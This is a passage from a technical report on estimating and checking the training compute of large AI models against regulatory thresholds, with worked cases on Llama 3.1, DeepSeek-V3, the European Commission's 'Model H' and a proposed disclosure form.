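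A developer can at least make its token count harder to invent by publishing the training schedule. Meta reports a schedule of 1.2 million updates, with batches of 4 million tokens at the start, 8 million until the model had processed 2.87 trillion tokens, and 16 million after that. This implies a total of about 16.3 trillion tokens, within 5% of the 15.6 trillion Meta reports. The match is about as good as one could expect, since the batch sizes are rounded. But all of these numbers come from Meta, so the check shows only that they are consistent with each other.

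An outsider can't confirm the parameter count or the number of training tokens for a model without published weights. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard the architecture and dataset size as trade secrets.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Most errors come from putting the wrong number into the formula. Their effects range from a few percent to a factor of more than thirty:

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the estimate |
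|---|---|---|
| Total parameters used for active ones | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 1.6 trillion instead of 49 billion | 33 times too high |
| Six operations charged for text the model only writes | Any reinforcement learning stage | That item 3 times too high |
| Dataset size used for tokens processed | Invented case: 5 trillion tokens, three passes | 67% too low |
| Dataset size used for tokens processed | Llama 3.1 405B: "about 15T" instead of 15.6 trillion | 4% too low |
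| Words used for tokens | Kaplan and colleagues' dataset: 16.2 billion words, 22.9 billion tokens | 29% too low |
| Later stages left out | DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% too low |

Using total parameters is the worst of these mistakes, and it is easy to make because headlines often give the total. It would put the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold as well as the European one. Readers can easily catch the mistake if the developer states both parameter counts.

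Mistakes about the data are harder to catch, because the number of tokens processed can be larger or smaller than the dataset. Developers repeat their best sources and may use only part of the others. Token length also varies between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Meta's averaged 3.17 characters of English per token for Llama 2 and 3.94 for Llama 3, so the newer one produces about a fifth fewer tokens from the same text. A token count taken from another developer's description of the same dataset can be wrong by that much.

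Leaving out later stages matters most for a model close to a threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist versions of its model, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then used them as teachers for the final one. The final model wrote answers, the specialists assigned probabilities to every possible next token, and the final model was trained to match those probabilities. If the specialists are the same size as the final model, each token takes ten operations per active parameter: two to write, two to score and six to train on. The European Commission's definition counts all ten. At that rate, about 600 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used in pre-training, would raise the total from 9.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

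## Estimating compute from chips, time and utilization

A verifier who doesn't have a trustworthy token count can start from the hardware. The hardware-based estimate of training compute (C) is:

C = n × t × P × U

Here n is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds, P is each chip's peak throughput in FLOP/s and U is utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend this method over the parameter-based one for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or dataset size.

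The number of chips and the utilization usually change during a project, so the verifier should calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) did this in *EngGPT2* for a small model from the Italian technology company Engineering Group. They trained it on Nvidia A100 chips, which peak at 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format.

| Stage | A100-hours | Average utilization | FLOP |
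|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Training on longer texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training (selected, higher-quality data) | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varied, below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| **Total** | **253,000** | | **5.7 × 10^22** |

The pre-training entry is 235,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 21% utilization. Applying that 21% to every stage would have raised the total by only 4%, because pre-training took 93% of the chip-hours. The error would be larger for a model with a long reinforcement learning stage.

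### Chip-hours

A total in chip-hours is more useful than a chip count with dates, because the count developers give is often the peak. Pre-training for EngGPT2 ran for about 23 days on up to 512 chips. If all 512 had run throughout, the total would have been about 283,000 chip-hours, 20% more than reported. For the training stage on longer texts, the same calculation gives about 10,000 chip-hours, five times the reported 2,000. Developers who publish counts and dates instead should therefore include each change in the count.

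In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) could estimate chip-hours more often and more reliably than the chip count or the training time alone. But they sometimes did so by dividing an estimate of training compute by the speed the chips achieved. Calculating training compute from those chip-hours would only return the original estimate. The verifier therefore needs to know whether chip-hours come from the developer's records or from a calculation. If chip-hours are missing, electricity use can sometimes be used instead.

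An estimate of the final run's compute also has to exclude chip-hours spent on other work. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. An estimate based on the whole project's chip-hours would therefore typically be more than double the final run's actual compute.

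### Peak throughput

The developer has to name the exact chip. In 16-bit formats, Nvidia's V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, the A100 at 312 trillion, the H100 at 989 trillion and the GB200 at 2,500 trillion, so mistaking one generation for the next changes the estimate by a factor of about three. Chips with similar names can also have different peaks. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on GB300 chips, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, lower than the figure for the older GB200.

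The peak also depends on the number format and on whether it assumes sparsity. Sparsity here means that half the parameters in each small group are zero, so the chip can skip them and work up to twice as fast. Ordinary training doesn't zero out parameters this way, so the verifier needs the "dense" peak, but chip makers often advertise the sparse peak. Epoch AI warns that an asterisk on Nvidia's A100 specification sheet marks the figures that assume sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gets the dense peak of one chip by dividing the total for a 72-chip rack by 72 and then by two.

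*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the dense peaks below for the H100, in trillions of FLOP/s. The last column doubles them.

| Number format | Dense peak | Peak assuming sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a reduced form of 32-bit numbers) | 495 | 989 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 989 | 1,978 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,978 | 3,956 |

A quoted peak of 1,978 could mean FP8 without sparsity or BF16 with it. For the hypothetical laboratory with 30,000 H100s, using the FP8 peak with sparsity instead of the dense BF16 peak would raise the estimate from 4.7 × 10^25 to about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

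Many developers now mix number formats within a run. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, calculate a combined peak by dividing the total number of operations by the time the chip would need if it ran each format at its peak speed. If an H100 performs half its operations in FP8 and half in BF16, the combined peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. A simple average would give 1,484, which is too high because the chip spends two-thirds of its time on the BF16 half. A verifier therefore needs the share of operations in each format.

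### How developers measure utilization

Developers usually calculate utilization from training speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard definition of model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is tokens processed per second multiplied by the operations required per token, divided by the chips' peak throughput. The "GPU utilization" shown on ordinary monitoring screens can stay high while a chip is mostly waiting for data from memory, so a developer who reports 95% "GPU utilization" hasn't disclosed the utilization figure needed to estimate compute.

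This definition makes the hardware-based estimate less independent than it looks. Multiplying MFU by peak throughput, the number of chips and time leaves only the number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token. If the developer miscounted either, the estimate will contain the same error.

Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips whose software overstated the number of operations about threefold because it assumed that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model were wider than they were. The software reported a utilization of 54%, which made the job look like one of the best in the company, but counters on the chips showed about 26%. These counters record the share of time that a chip's matrix-multiplication units are active. Multiplying that share by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum gives a utilization that doesn't depend on anyone's description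 of the model. Across 608 jobs on H100s, the two methods gave almost the same average utilization, 25.1% and 25.0%, but their estimates for individual jobs differed by an average of 6 percentage points.

Chip counters also include recomputation, which MFU leaves out because the model doesn't need it, so they tend to give higher figures than MFU. Google's paper on its PaLM model popularized MFU, and *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports it alongside "hardware FLOP utilization", which includes the repeated operations. For a model with 530 billion parameters, MFU was 56.0% and hardware FLOP utilization was 57.0%. The gap was small because the paper's method repeats very few operations.

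With full recomputation, each training step for the same model took 49.05 seconds instead of 37.83. The useful work per step was unchanged, so MFU must have been about 43%. The chips were just as busy as before, performing roughly eight operations for every six the model needed, which puts hardware utilization at about 58%. A verifier who used the 58% would overestimate training compute by a third, so a developer should say whether it is reporting MFU or hardware utilization.

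The verifier also has to multiply utilization by the same peak throughput that was used to calculate it. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI training systems, routinely calculates utilization against the BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does the same for training in a 4-bit format, and notes that the result can exceed 100%. This causes no error if the verifier multiplies by the BF16 peak, but multiplying by the much higher 4-bit peak would inflate the compute estimate several times over.

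### Why utilization is low, and what recent runs achieved

When the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute profiled the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, communication between chips took 52% of the recorded working time. Some of the model's attention calculations also left the arithmetic units mostly idle because the chips were fetching scattered data.

Even a chip that is never idle can't sustain its advertised peak. Pedersen and colleagues ran continuous matrix multiplication on an H100 and found that its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to limit power and heat. The advertised peak assumes 1,830 MHz, so the chip could have reached at most 74% of that peak.

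Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. Several recent measurements are at or below the bottom of these ranges. The table's figure for *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of small Romanian language models, is its reported 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP divided by the FLOP that its 5,682 H100-hours could have delivered at peak. The Ascend figures are from the Shenzhen institute's report, *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026).

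| Training | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf v1, pre-training | H100 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training by the Shenzhen institute | Ascend 910C | 34.22% (11.67% before optimization) |
| 608 jobs studied by Pedersen and colleagues | H100 | 25% on average |
| EngGPT2, pre-training | A100 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam, pre-training | GB300 | 21% at steady speed, 18% on average |
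| Beam, mid-training on texts of 512,000 tokens | GB300 | 7.7% |

The institute started from an openly available recipe and nearly tripled its utilization on Ascend chips by reorganizing how the chips shared the work and rewriting the slowest code. An outside estimate for the same model on the same type of chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly three, depending on how good the developer's engineers were. The figure is for post-training, so it is weak evidence of the utilization DeepSeek achieved when it pre-trained the model.

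### ImageGPT, and how errors multiply

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days but gave neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, since a large company would probably have used the faster option in 2020, and a utilization of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

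If a developer doesn't report the number format, or whether the run used the chip's matrix-multiplication units, an estimate for a V100 can be off by a factor of about four. The table repeats the calculation for other utilizations and for a format with a quarter of the peak throughput, with results in units of 10^21 FLOP.

| Peak throughput | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 trillion FLOP/s | 5.4 | **8.1** | 13.5 | 16.2 |
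| About 31 trillion FLOP/s | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The highest estimate is twelve times the lowest because utilization is uncertain by a factor of three and speed by a factor of four. Small errors also multiply. If the chip count, the time and the utilization are each 10% too high, the estimate is 33% too high.

Some gaps cost far more accuracy than others:

| Missing input | Likely size of the error |
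|---|---|
| Utilization, if it is between 20% and 60% and the verifier assumes 35% | Up to a factor of 1.7 |
| Whether the peak assumes sparsity | Factor of 2 |
| Number format | Factor of 2 between BF16 and FP8 on an H100, about 4 on a V100 |
| Chip generation | Factor of about 3 for neighboring generations |
| Chip-hours | No fixed limit |

Missing chip-hours add the most uncertainty to a compute estimate. When Epoch AI has to guess both the training time and the hardware, it usually grades the estimate "speculative" (within a factor of 31). Missing utilization matters least, as long as the true figure is in the usual range. In Beam's mid-training it was 7.7%, so assuming 35% would overstate compute by more than a factor of four.

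### Failures, idle time and shared chips

Reflection disclosed unusually full details about Beam's pre-training, which ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. Only 16.9 days, or 77% of that time, went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and the remaining 3.3 days went mostly to failures, restarts and repeating lost work. The run recovered 103 times, typically taking about 10 minutes to resume training and another half hour or so to get back to 90% of normal speed. Because of the slow periods after restarts, utilization averaged 18%, compared with 21% when training ran steadily.

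The correct calculation therefore combines 16.9 days with 18%, which gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the parameter-based estimate of 3.3 × 10^24. Combining the full 21.9 days with the steady 21% gives 5.5 × 10^24, which is about 50% too high even though both inputs are accurate. A verifier who knew only the chips and the dates and assumed 40% utilization would get 1.05 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that pre-training alone had crossed the European threshold.

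Failures don't always have this large an effect. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilization by only about 1% in training Llama 3, even though a chip failed every three hours. They also point out that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which would make logs for every chip unwieldy. They suggest that regulators instead accept the average chip count, the average utilization and the total running time. This works only if all three figures cover the same hours, so the developer should say whether the running time and the utilization each include interruptions.

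The hardware-based method captures everything the chips do, which helps when the training technique is unusual, but it is harder to use on shared clusters because it doesn't show which job the operations belonged to. According to Erben and colleagues, utilization can't be measured separately for two programs running on one chip. When the programs use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, which errs toward overestimating compute. A developer can avoid the problem by giving each job its own chips and recording the allocation. Reflection did something similar, reserving 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job and running less important work on the spares. At that ratio, 6,144 training chips imply 6,912 installed chips, so counting racks would overestimate the number of training chips by 12.5%.

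Reinforcement learning leaves the largest gap in Beam's figures. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as for pre-training. For every chip training the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran models to produce training material. But the company's table of utilization figures covers only pre-training and mid-training. Training software may not record utilization for the chips producing that material. *Planner-R1* (2025), a paper on training small models to plan, added up its reinforcement learning compute step by step but left out text generation, because its software reported utilization only for the parameter updates. If Beam's chips averaged 5% of their 16-bit peak during reinforcement learning, that stage and pre-training together took about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At about 11%, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP.

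## Comparing the two estimates and finding which disclosures suffice

When a developer discloses active parameters, training tokens, chip-hours and the type of chip, a verifier can make both estimates except for one missing number, the utilization. Assuming a value for it would waste the comparison. It is better to work out what the utilization must have been and ask whether that is believable:

implied utilization = (6 × N × D) / (chip-hours × 3,600 × P)

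N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the chip's peak throughput in FLOP/s. The top line is the computation needed to train the model, and the bottom line is the most computation the chips could have done.

A result above 100% is impossible, and Pedersen and colleagues found that the practical limit on an H100 is nearer 74%. A result above that limit means that the developer overstated the number of parameters or tokens or understated the chip-hours, or that the verifier used the wrong peak performance for the chip.

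Low results are harder to interpret. A badly organized run can waste any amount of chip time, so a developer may have reported honestly even if the result is 10%. But the chip-hours might cover other work, the model might have needed operations that 6ND leaves out, or the developer might have understated its tokens to stay below a threshold. A low result is a reason to question the developer, but it doesn't prove anything by itself.

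### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalog page reproduces, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. At their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time. The parameter-based estimate of 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies 35% utilization.

That is lower than any utilization Meta reported for the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when the model trained on texts of 131,072 tokens. Two things explain the difference.

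The first is attention, which 6ND omits. Using the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP raises the implied utilization to 37%. Meta's own percentages probably include attention. Switching to very long texts increases the work per token by well over half, so if Meta had left attention out, its reported utilization should have fallen much further than from 41% to 38%.

The other is lost time. Meta had 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The 41% figure applies only to time spent training, but the 30.84 million chip-hours presumably include the interruptions. At the reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP would take 28.2 million chip-hours, or 91% of the total. That is consistent with the share Meta reports, so a verifier who knows what each figure covers can reconcile them.

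The verifier also has to take the chip-hours from the row for the model being checked. The same card gives a total of 39.3 million hours for three models of different sizes, and dividing by that total would lower the implied utilization to 27%.

### DeepSeek-V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. The H800 is Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The parameter-based estimate is 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips could have delivered 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, so the implied utilization is 35%.

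But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, and the 8-bit peak is twice as high. The same amount of computation in the same run implies a utilization of only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak.

Zhao and colleagues later published the figures needed for a finer comparison. Using their count of 250 billion operations per token instead of 6N (222 billion) gives an implied utilization of 39.0%, close to the 38.94% they report against the 16-bit peak. They also report 43.73% for the same training speed. That higher figure includes comparisons of every token with every other token in the text, although the model only needs to compare each token with earlier ones, as the lower figure assumes. A developer that reports utilization should say how it counted attention, since that choice alone changes the figure by 12%.

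We can also use the two percentages to calculate how much of the computation was attention. Counting the unneeded half of the comparisons adds about 30 billion operations per token, so the needed half must also take about 30 billion. Subtracting that from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, almost exactly 6N.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because DeepSeek's chip-hours may not be an independent record. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2,664,000 chip-hours. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which works out to about the same rate. DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from its training speed and token count, without adding time for interruptions. It describes the run as unusually stable, so there may have been little time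 to add. But if hours, speed and utilization all come from one measurement, comparing them can reveal only arithmetic errors.

The test also cannot settle whether DeepSeek used more chips than it declared. If the run had taken twice as many chip-hours, utilization at the 16-bit peak would have been 17%, slightly below what Reflection reported for Beam's pre-training. Halving the declared hours would raise the implied utilization to 69%, which is barely achievable in 16-bit arithmetic. The published figure of 2.664 million hours, the main basis of DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost, is believable, but so are considerably higher figures.

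### Model H

One example in the European Commission's guidelines fails the test. To justify the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters. For "Model H", a language model, it took 370,000 H100-hours from the model card, assumed 50% utilization and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

If Model H has one billion parameters, 6ND reaches that figure only with 108 trillion training tokens. The Commission's other examples each used at most 36 trillion.

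Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, because the model card on Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* page lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. Meta also lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, which makes the parameter-based estimate 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, rounds the size down to one billion parameters and gets 5.4 × 10^22. The Commission's figure is ten to twelve times as high as these estimates.

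The discrepancy matters because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold. Model H has the highest compute of the Commission's eight examples, but under the parameter-based estimate it would have the lowest. The Commission asks providers for estimates accurate to within 30%. It could have caught the problem by multiplying the parameter count on the model card by the token count, then by six.

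The assumed utilization is the most likely cause of the difference between the two estimates. Meta's hours and tokens imply a utilization of 5%, a tenth of what the Commission assumed. The figures for Meta's other models make such a low utilization less surprising. The table uses 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model, about 15 trillion for the other two Llama 3.1 models, and 9 trillion for the Llama 3.2 models. The 460,000 hours for Llama 3.2 3B come from NVIDIA's copy of the model card.

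| Model | 6ND (FLOP) | H100-hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 460,000 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 370,000 | 5% |

Utilization varies sevenfold across one company's models, even on the same type of chip. An outsider who used the largest model's utilization to estimate the smallest model's training compute would be off by that factor.

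Still, 5% is low enough to need an explanation. Meta trained the two Llama 3.2 models partly to match the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B assigned to each token, and running those teachers takes far more compute than training a small student. But Meta lists that work separately, as 86,000 chip-hours shared between the two students. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, less than half of the Commission's figure. The two teachers therefore can't both have processed all 9 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

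Comparing the two students suggests that something else also used chip time. The 3B model needed 2.6 times as much compute as the 1B model but only 24% more chip-hours. If the extra 90,000 hours went entirely into the extra compute, the chips ran at 33% utilization during them, about the same as for the 405B model. Then about 310,000 hours in each run did not depend on the student's size. Loading stored teacher probabilities could explain this, as could running teachers during training without recording that use separately. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, and only Meta could say what the hours were used for.

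Meta made the Llama 3.2 models by pruning a larger model (removing some of its parameters) and then training what was left. If some of the 370,000 hours went into training the model before it reached its final size, 6ND with 1.23 billion parameters is too low. The parent model's training may also count. If the parent was Llama 3.1 8B, the Commission's rule on reused weights would add 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to the cumulative total, although the guidelines state that rule only for cumulative compute, not for the 10^23 test.

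Attention probably explains little of the gap, unless Meta trained mostly on very long texts. The guidelines don't help a provider decide when attention can be ignored. They allow 6ND when a model's parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of the text length in tokens, which is true of every billion-parameter model. This looks like a slip, because the comparison should use the model's width instead of its parameter count.

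### How closely the methods agree

Model H is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues compared parameter-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's data whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R² was 0.897, so one set of estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. In an earlier comparison of a few models, Epoch AI found no difference larger than a factor of 1.7 and concluded that the methods tend to agree within a factor of two.

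Erben and colleagues treat that factor of two as a maximum, which doesn't fit their statistics. Suppose each gap is the larger estimate divided by the smaller. If all 23 gaps were between 1 and 2 and averaged 1.4, their standard deviation could be at most about 0.5. The reported standard deviation is 0.68, so at least one model must have a gap above 2.

The R² is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are for any single model. When models range from small to very large, estimates can be wrong by a factor of two and still correlate strongly. The 23 models are also a favorable sample, because their developers were unusually open. If some of those developers calculated utilization from their token counts, the two estimates for their models were bound to agree.

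Much of the average gap probably arises because outsiders have to guess utilization, while developers don't. For Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, the two methods agree to within about 1% when the calculation uses the developers' detailed operation counts, reported utilization and, in Meta's case, the time lost to interruptions. Regulators can therefore expect the two estimates to agree more closely when a company calculates them from its own logs than when a researcher calculates them from the company's papers.

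### How large a misstatement would pass

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraud, since the provider supplies all the inputs, and that a gap is harder to attribute to deceit because the estimates can also differ for honest reasons. A tenfold tolerance also allows misstatements large enough to make the compute threshold ineffective.

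Suppose Meta had reported 1.7 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B instead of 15.6 trillion and left everything else unchanged. The parameter-based estimate would fall to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold of 10^25. The hardware-based estimate, at 37% utilization, would stay at 4.1 × 10^25. The estimates would differ by a factor of 9.8, so the declaration would pass, even though it would imply utilization under 4%.

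The tolerance can be even wider in practice. If honest disclosures would make the parameter-based estimate twice the hardware-based one, the developer could understate the parameter-based estimate by a factor of 20 before the gap reached a factor of ten. Model H would also pass, with a gap of 9.8.

The Commission's own accuracy requirement suggests a tighter limit. An estimate that satisfies the 30% margin can be too low by a factor of up to 1.3 or too high by a factor of up to 1/0.7. Two such estimates of the same quantity can therefore differ by at most a factor of 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9. A larger gap shows that at least one of them is outside the margin, or that they don't cover the same work. It would make sense for a regulator to ask for an explanation at that point, and to find non-compliance only if the provider can't give one. At present the regulator may never see a gap, because the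 guidelines let providers choose either method.

The choice of average also affects the combined estimate. In the body of their study, Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product). In the annex, which contains the guidance a provider would follow, they instead recommend the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum). The table gives each average as a multiple of the lower estimate.

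| Gap between the estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 2 times | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 5 times | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| 10 times | 5.50 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10.0 | 1.98 |

If a provider makes both estimates honestly, the choice between the harmonic and geometric mean hardly matters. When the estimates are far apart, the harmonic mean stays close to the lower one and is always less than twice its value. A provider that got one estimate down to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore stay below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, however high the other estimate was. In the example with 1.7 trillion tokens, the harmonic mean is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, while the geometric mean is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above it.

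Neither average corrects an error in the estimates it combines. For Model H, the geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 and the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23, but there is no reason to think the chips performed either amount of useful work. When the two estimates are far apart, the provider should find the cause and correct the wrong estimate.

### Which disclosures suffice

A verifier can estimate training compute from a short list of facts, but needs at least one more fact to check the estimate. The accuracy figures in the table below assume that the developer's inputs are true and cover the same stage of training.

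| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can estimate | Likely accuracy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total only | Nothing further | Unknown | None |
| Active parameters and training tokens | Parameter-based estimate | Usually within about 15%, worse for very long texts or reinforcement learning | None for tokens; parameters can be counted if the weights are public |
| Chip-hours and chip type | Upper limit, and a hardware-based estimate with assumed format and utilization | Factor of 1.7 in the usual range of utilization, another factor of 2 if the format is unclear, about 7 for Llama 3.2 1B | None |
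| Chip-hours, chip type, format and utilization | Hardware-based estimate without assumptions | A few percent, if utilization covers the same hours | None |
| A total, chip-hours and chip type | Implied utilization of the stated total | As good as the total | Rough: impossible totals, and doubtful ones |
| Active parameters, tokens, chip-hours and chip type | Parameter-based estimate and implied utilization | Usually within about 15% | Rough: often an error of more than a factor of 2 in one input |
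| All of these plus format and utilization | Both estimates without assumptions | A few percent | Errors of more than a few percent in one input, if utilization is measured independently |

Epoch AI calls a hardware-based estimate unambiguous when the developer reports the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilization. These five facts make the calculation clear, but any of them could be false, and they give outsiders nothing to compare the estimate with.

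Disclosing total training compute, chip-hours and chip type lets outsiders reject some claims without revealing the model's size or the amount of data, the details companies are most likely to guard. If the hypothetical laboratory from the beginning published only its 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP and 32.4 million H100-hours, a reader could calculate a utilization of about 40% and find the claim reasonable. A claim of 10^26 FLOP from the same number of chip-hours would imply 87% utilization, more than an H100 can sustain in 16-bit arithmetic.

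A developer can disclose training speed instead of utilization. Meta reported a speed of about 380 tokens per second per A100 for its first LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) used this to calculate a utilization of 49.46%. Multiplying the speed by chip-hours also gives the number of tokens, which a verifier can compare with the stated number. But Meta calculated its 21-day training time from the speed and dataset size, so the comparison would be circular here, as it seems to be for DeepSeek-V3.

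The last row of the table therefore depends on where the numbers come from. If a developer calculates utilization from the token count, that utilization can't help check the count. Chip counters and the hours recorded by a job scheduler (the software that assigns chips to tasks) don't depend on the token count, so a developer with both can make two estimates that share almost no inputs.

### A disclosure form

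Erben and colleagues list the documents that providers should keep for regulators, including the allocation of chips to each stage, utilization, training duration, parameter counts and the method of estimation. They don't name training tokens or the number format, although a full account of the method would have to include both. The form below has a field for each. A developer would fill in one copy for each stage of training and attach the statement of scope. The entries are for the pre-training of Model X, an invented example. Its scope statement listed 7.20 × 10^24 FLOP for this stage.

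| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model, release and stage | Model X, release 1.0, pre-training |
| Training compute and definition used | 7.20 × 10^24 FLOP; European Commission guidelines of July 18, 2025, annex A.1 |
| Parameters: total and active | 900 billion; 100 billion |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 12 trillion |
| Text lengths | 4,096 tokens throughout |
| Operations per token | 6 × 10^11, attention not counted |
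| Exact chip type | H100, 80 GB |
| Chip-hours and their source | 5.3 million, from job scheduler records |
| Interruptions | Included in the chip-hours |
| Number format and peak used | BF16; 989 trillion FLOP/s, without sparsity |
| Utilization and how measured | 51%, from chip counters, averaged over all 5.3 million hours |
| Recomputation | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, included in the 51% |

The parameters and tokens give 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13, or 7.20 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips could have performed 1.89 × 10^25 operations in 5.3 million hours, and 51% of that is 9.6 × 10^24. Subtracting the recomputation leaves 7.2 × 10^24, which matches the claim and implies an ordinary utilization of 38%. If the developer had not disclosed the recomputation, the chip-based estimate would have appeared a third too high, even though the developer's figures were accurate.

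## Estimating compute when little is disclosed, and how large the errors are

When a developer publishes neither token counts nor chip-hours, outsiders usually have to estimate training compute from leaks, remarks about cost, figures for similar models, the model's test scores, and guesses about the developer's chips. Such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Leaks and remarks about cost

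OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4, on what chips or for how long. Epoch AI based its estimate on second-hand reports, from which it could roughly infer the hardware and duration. The best-known report, from the newsletter SemiAnalysis in 2023, described about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization. Those figures give 1.9 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

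That narrow range assumes that the report is true. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Applying that factor to the middle of the range gives 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The arithmetic is the same as for a disclosed run, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the inputs.

Sometimes outsiders have only the cost of training to work from. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Invented but plausible inputs easily produce a range that wide. At the low end, $30 million at $3 per chip-hour buys 10 million H100-hours, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of the 16-bit peak. At the high end, $70 million at $2 per chip-hour buys 35 million H100-hours, or 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP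 at 40% of the 8-bit peak.

### Similar models, trends and chip supplies

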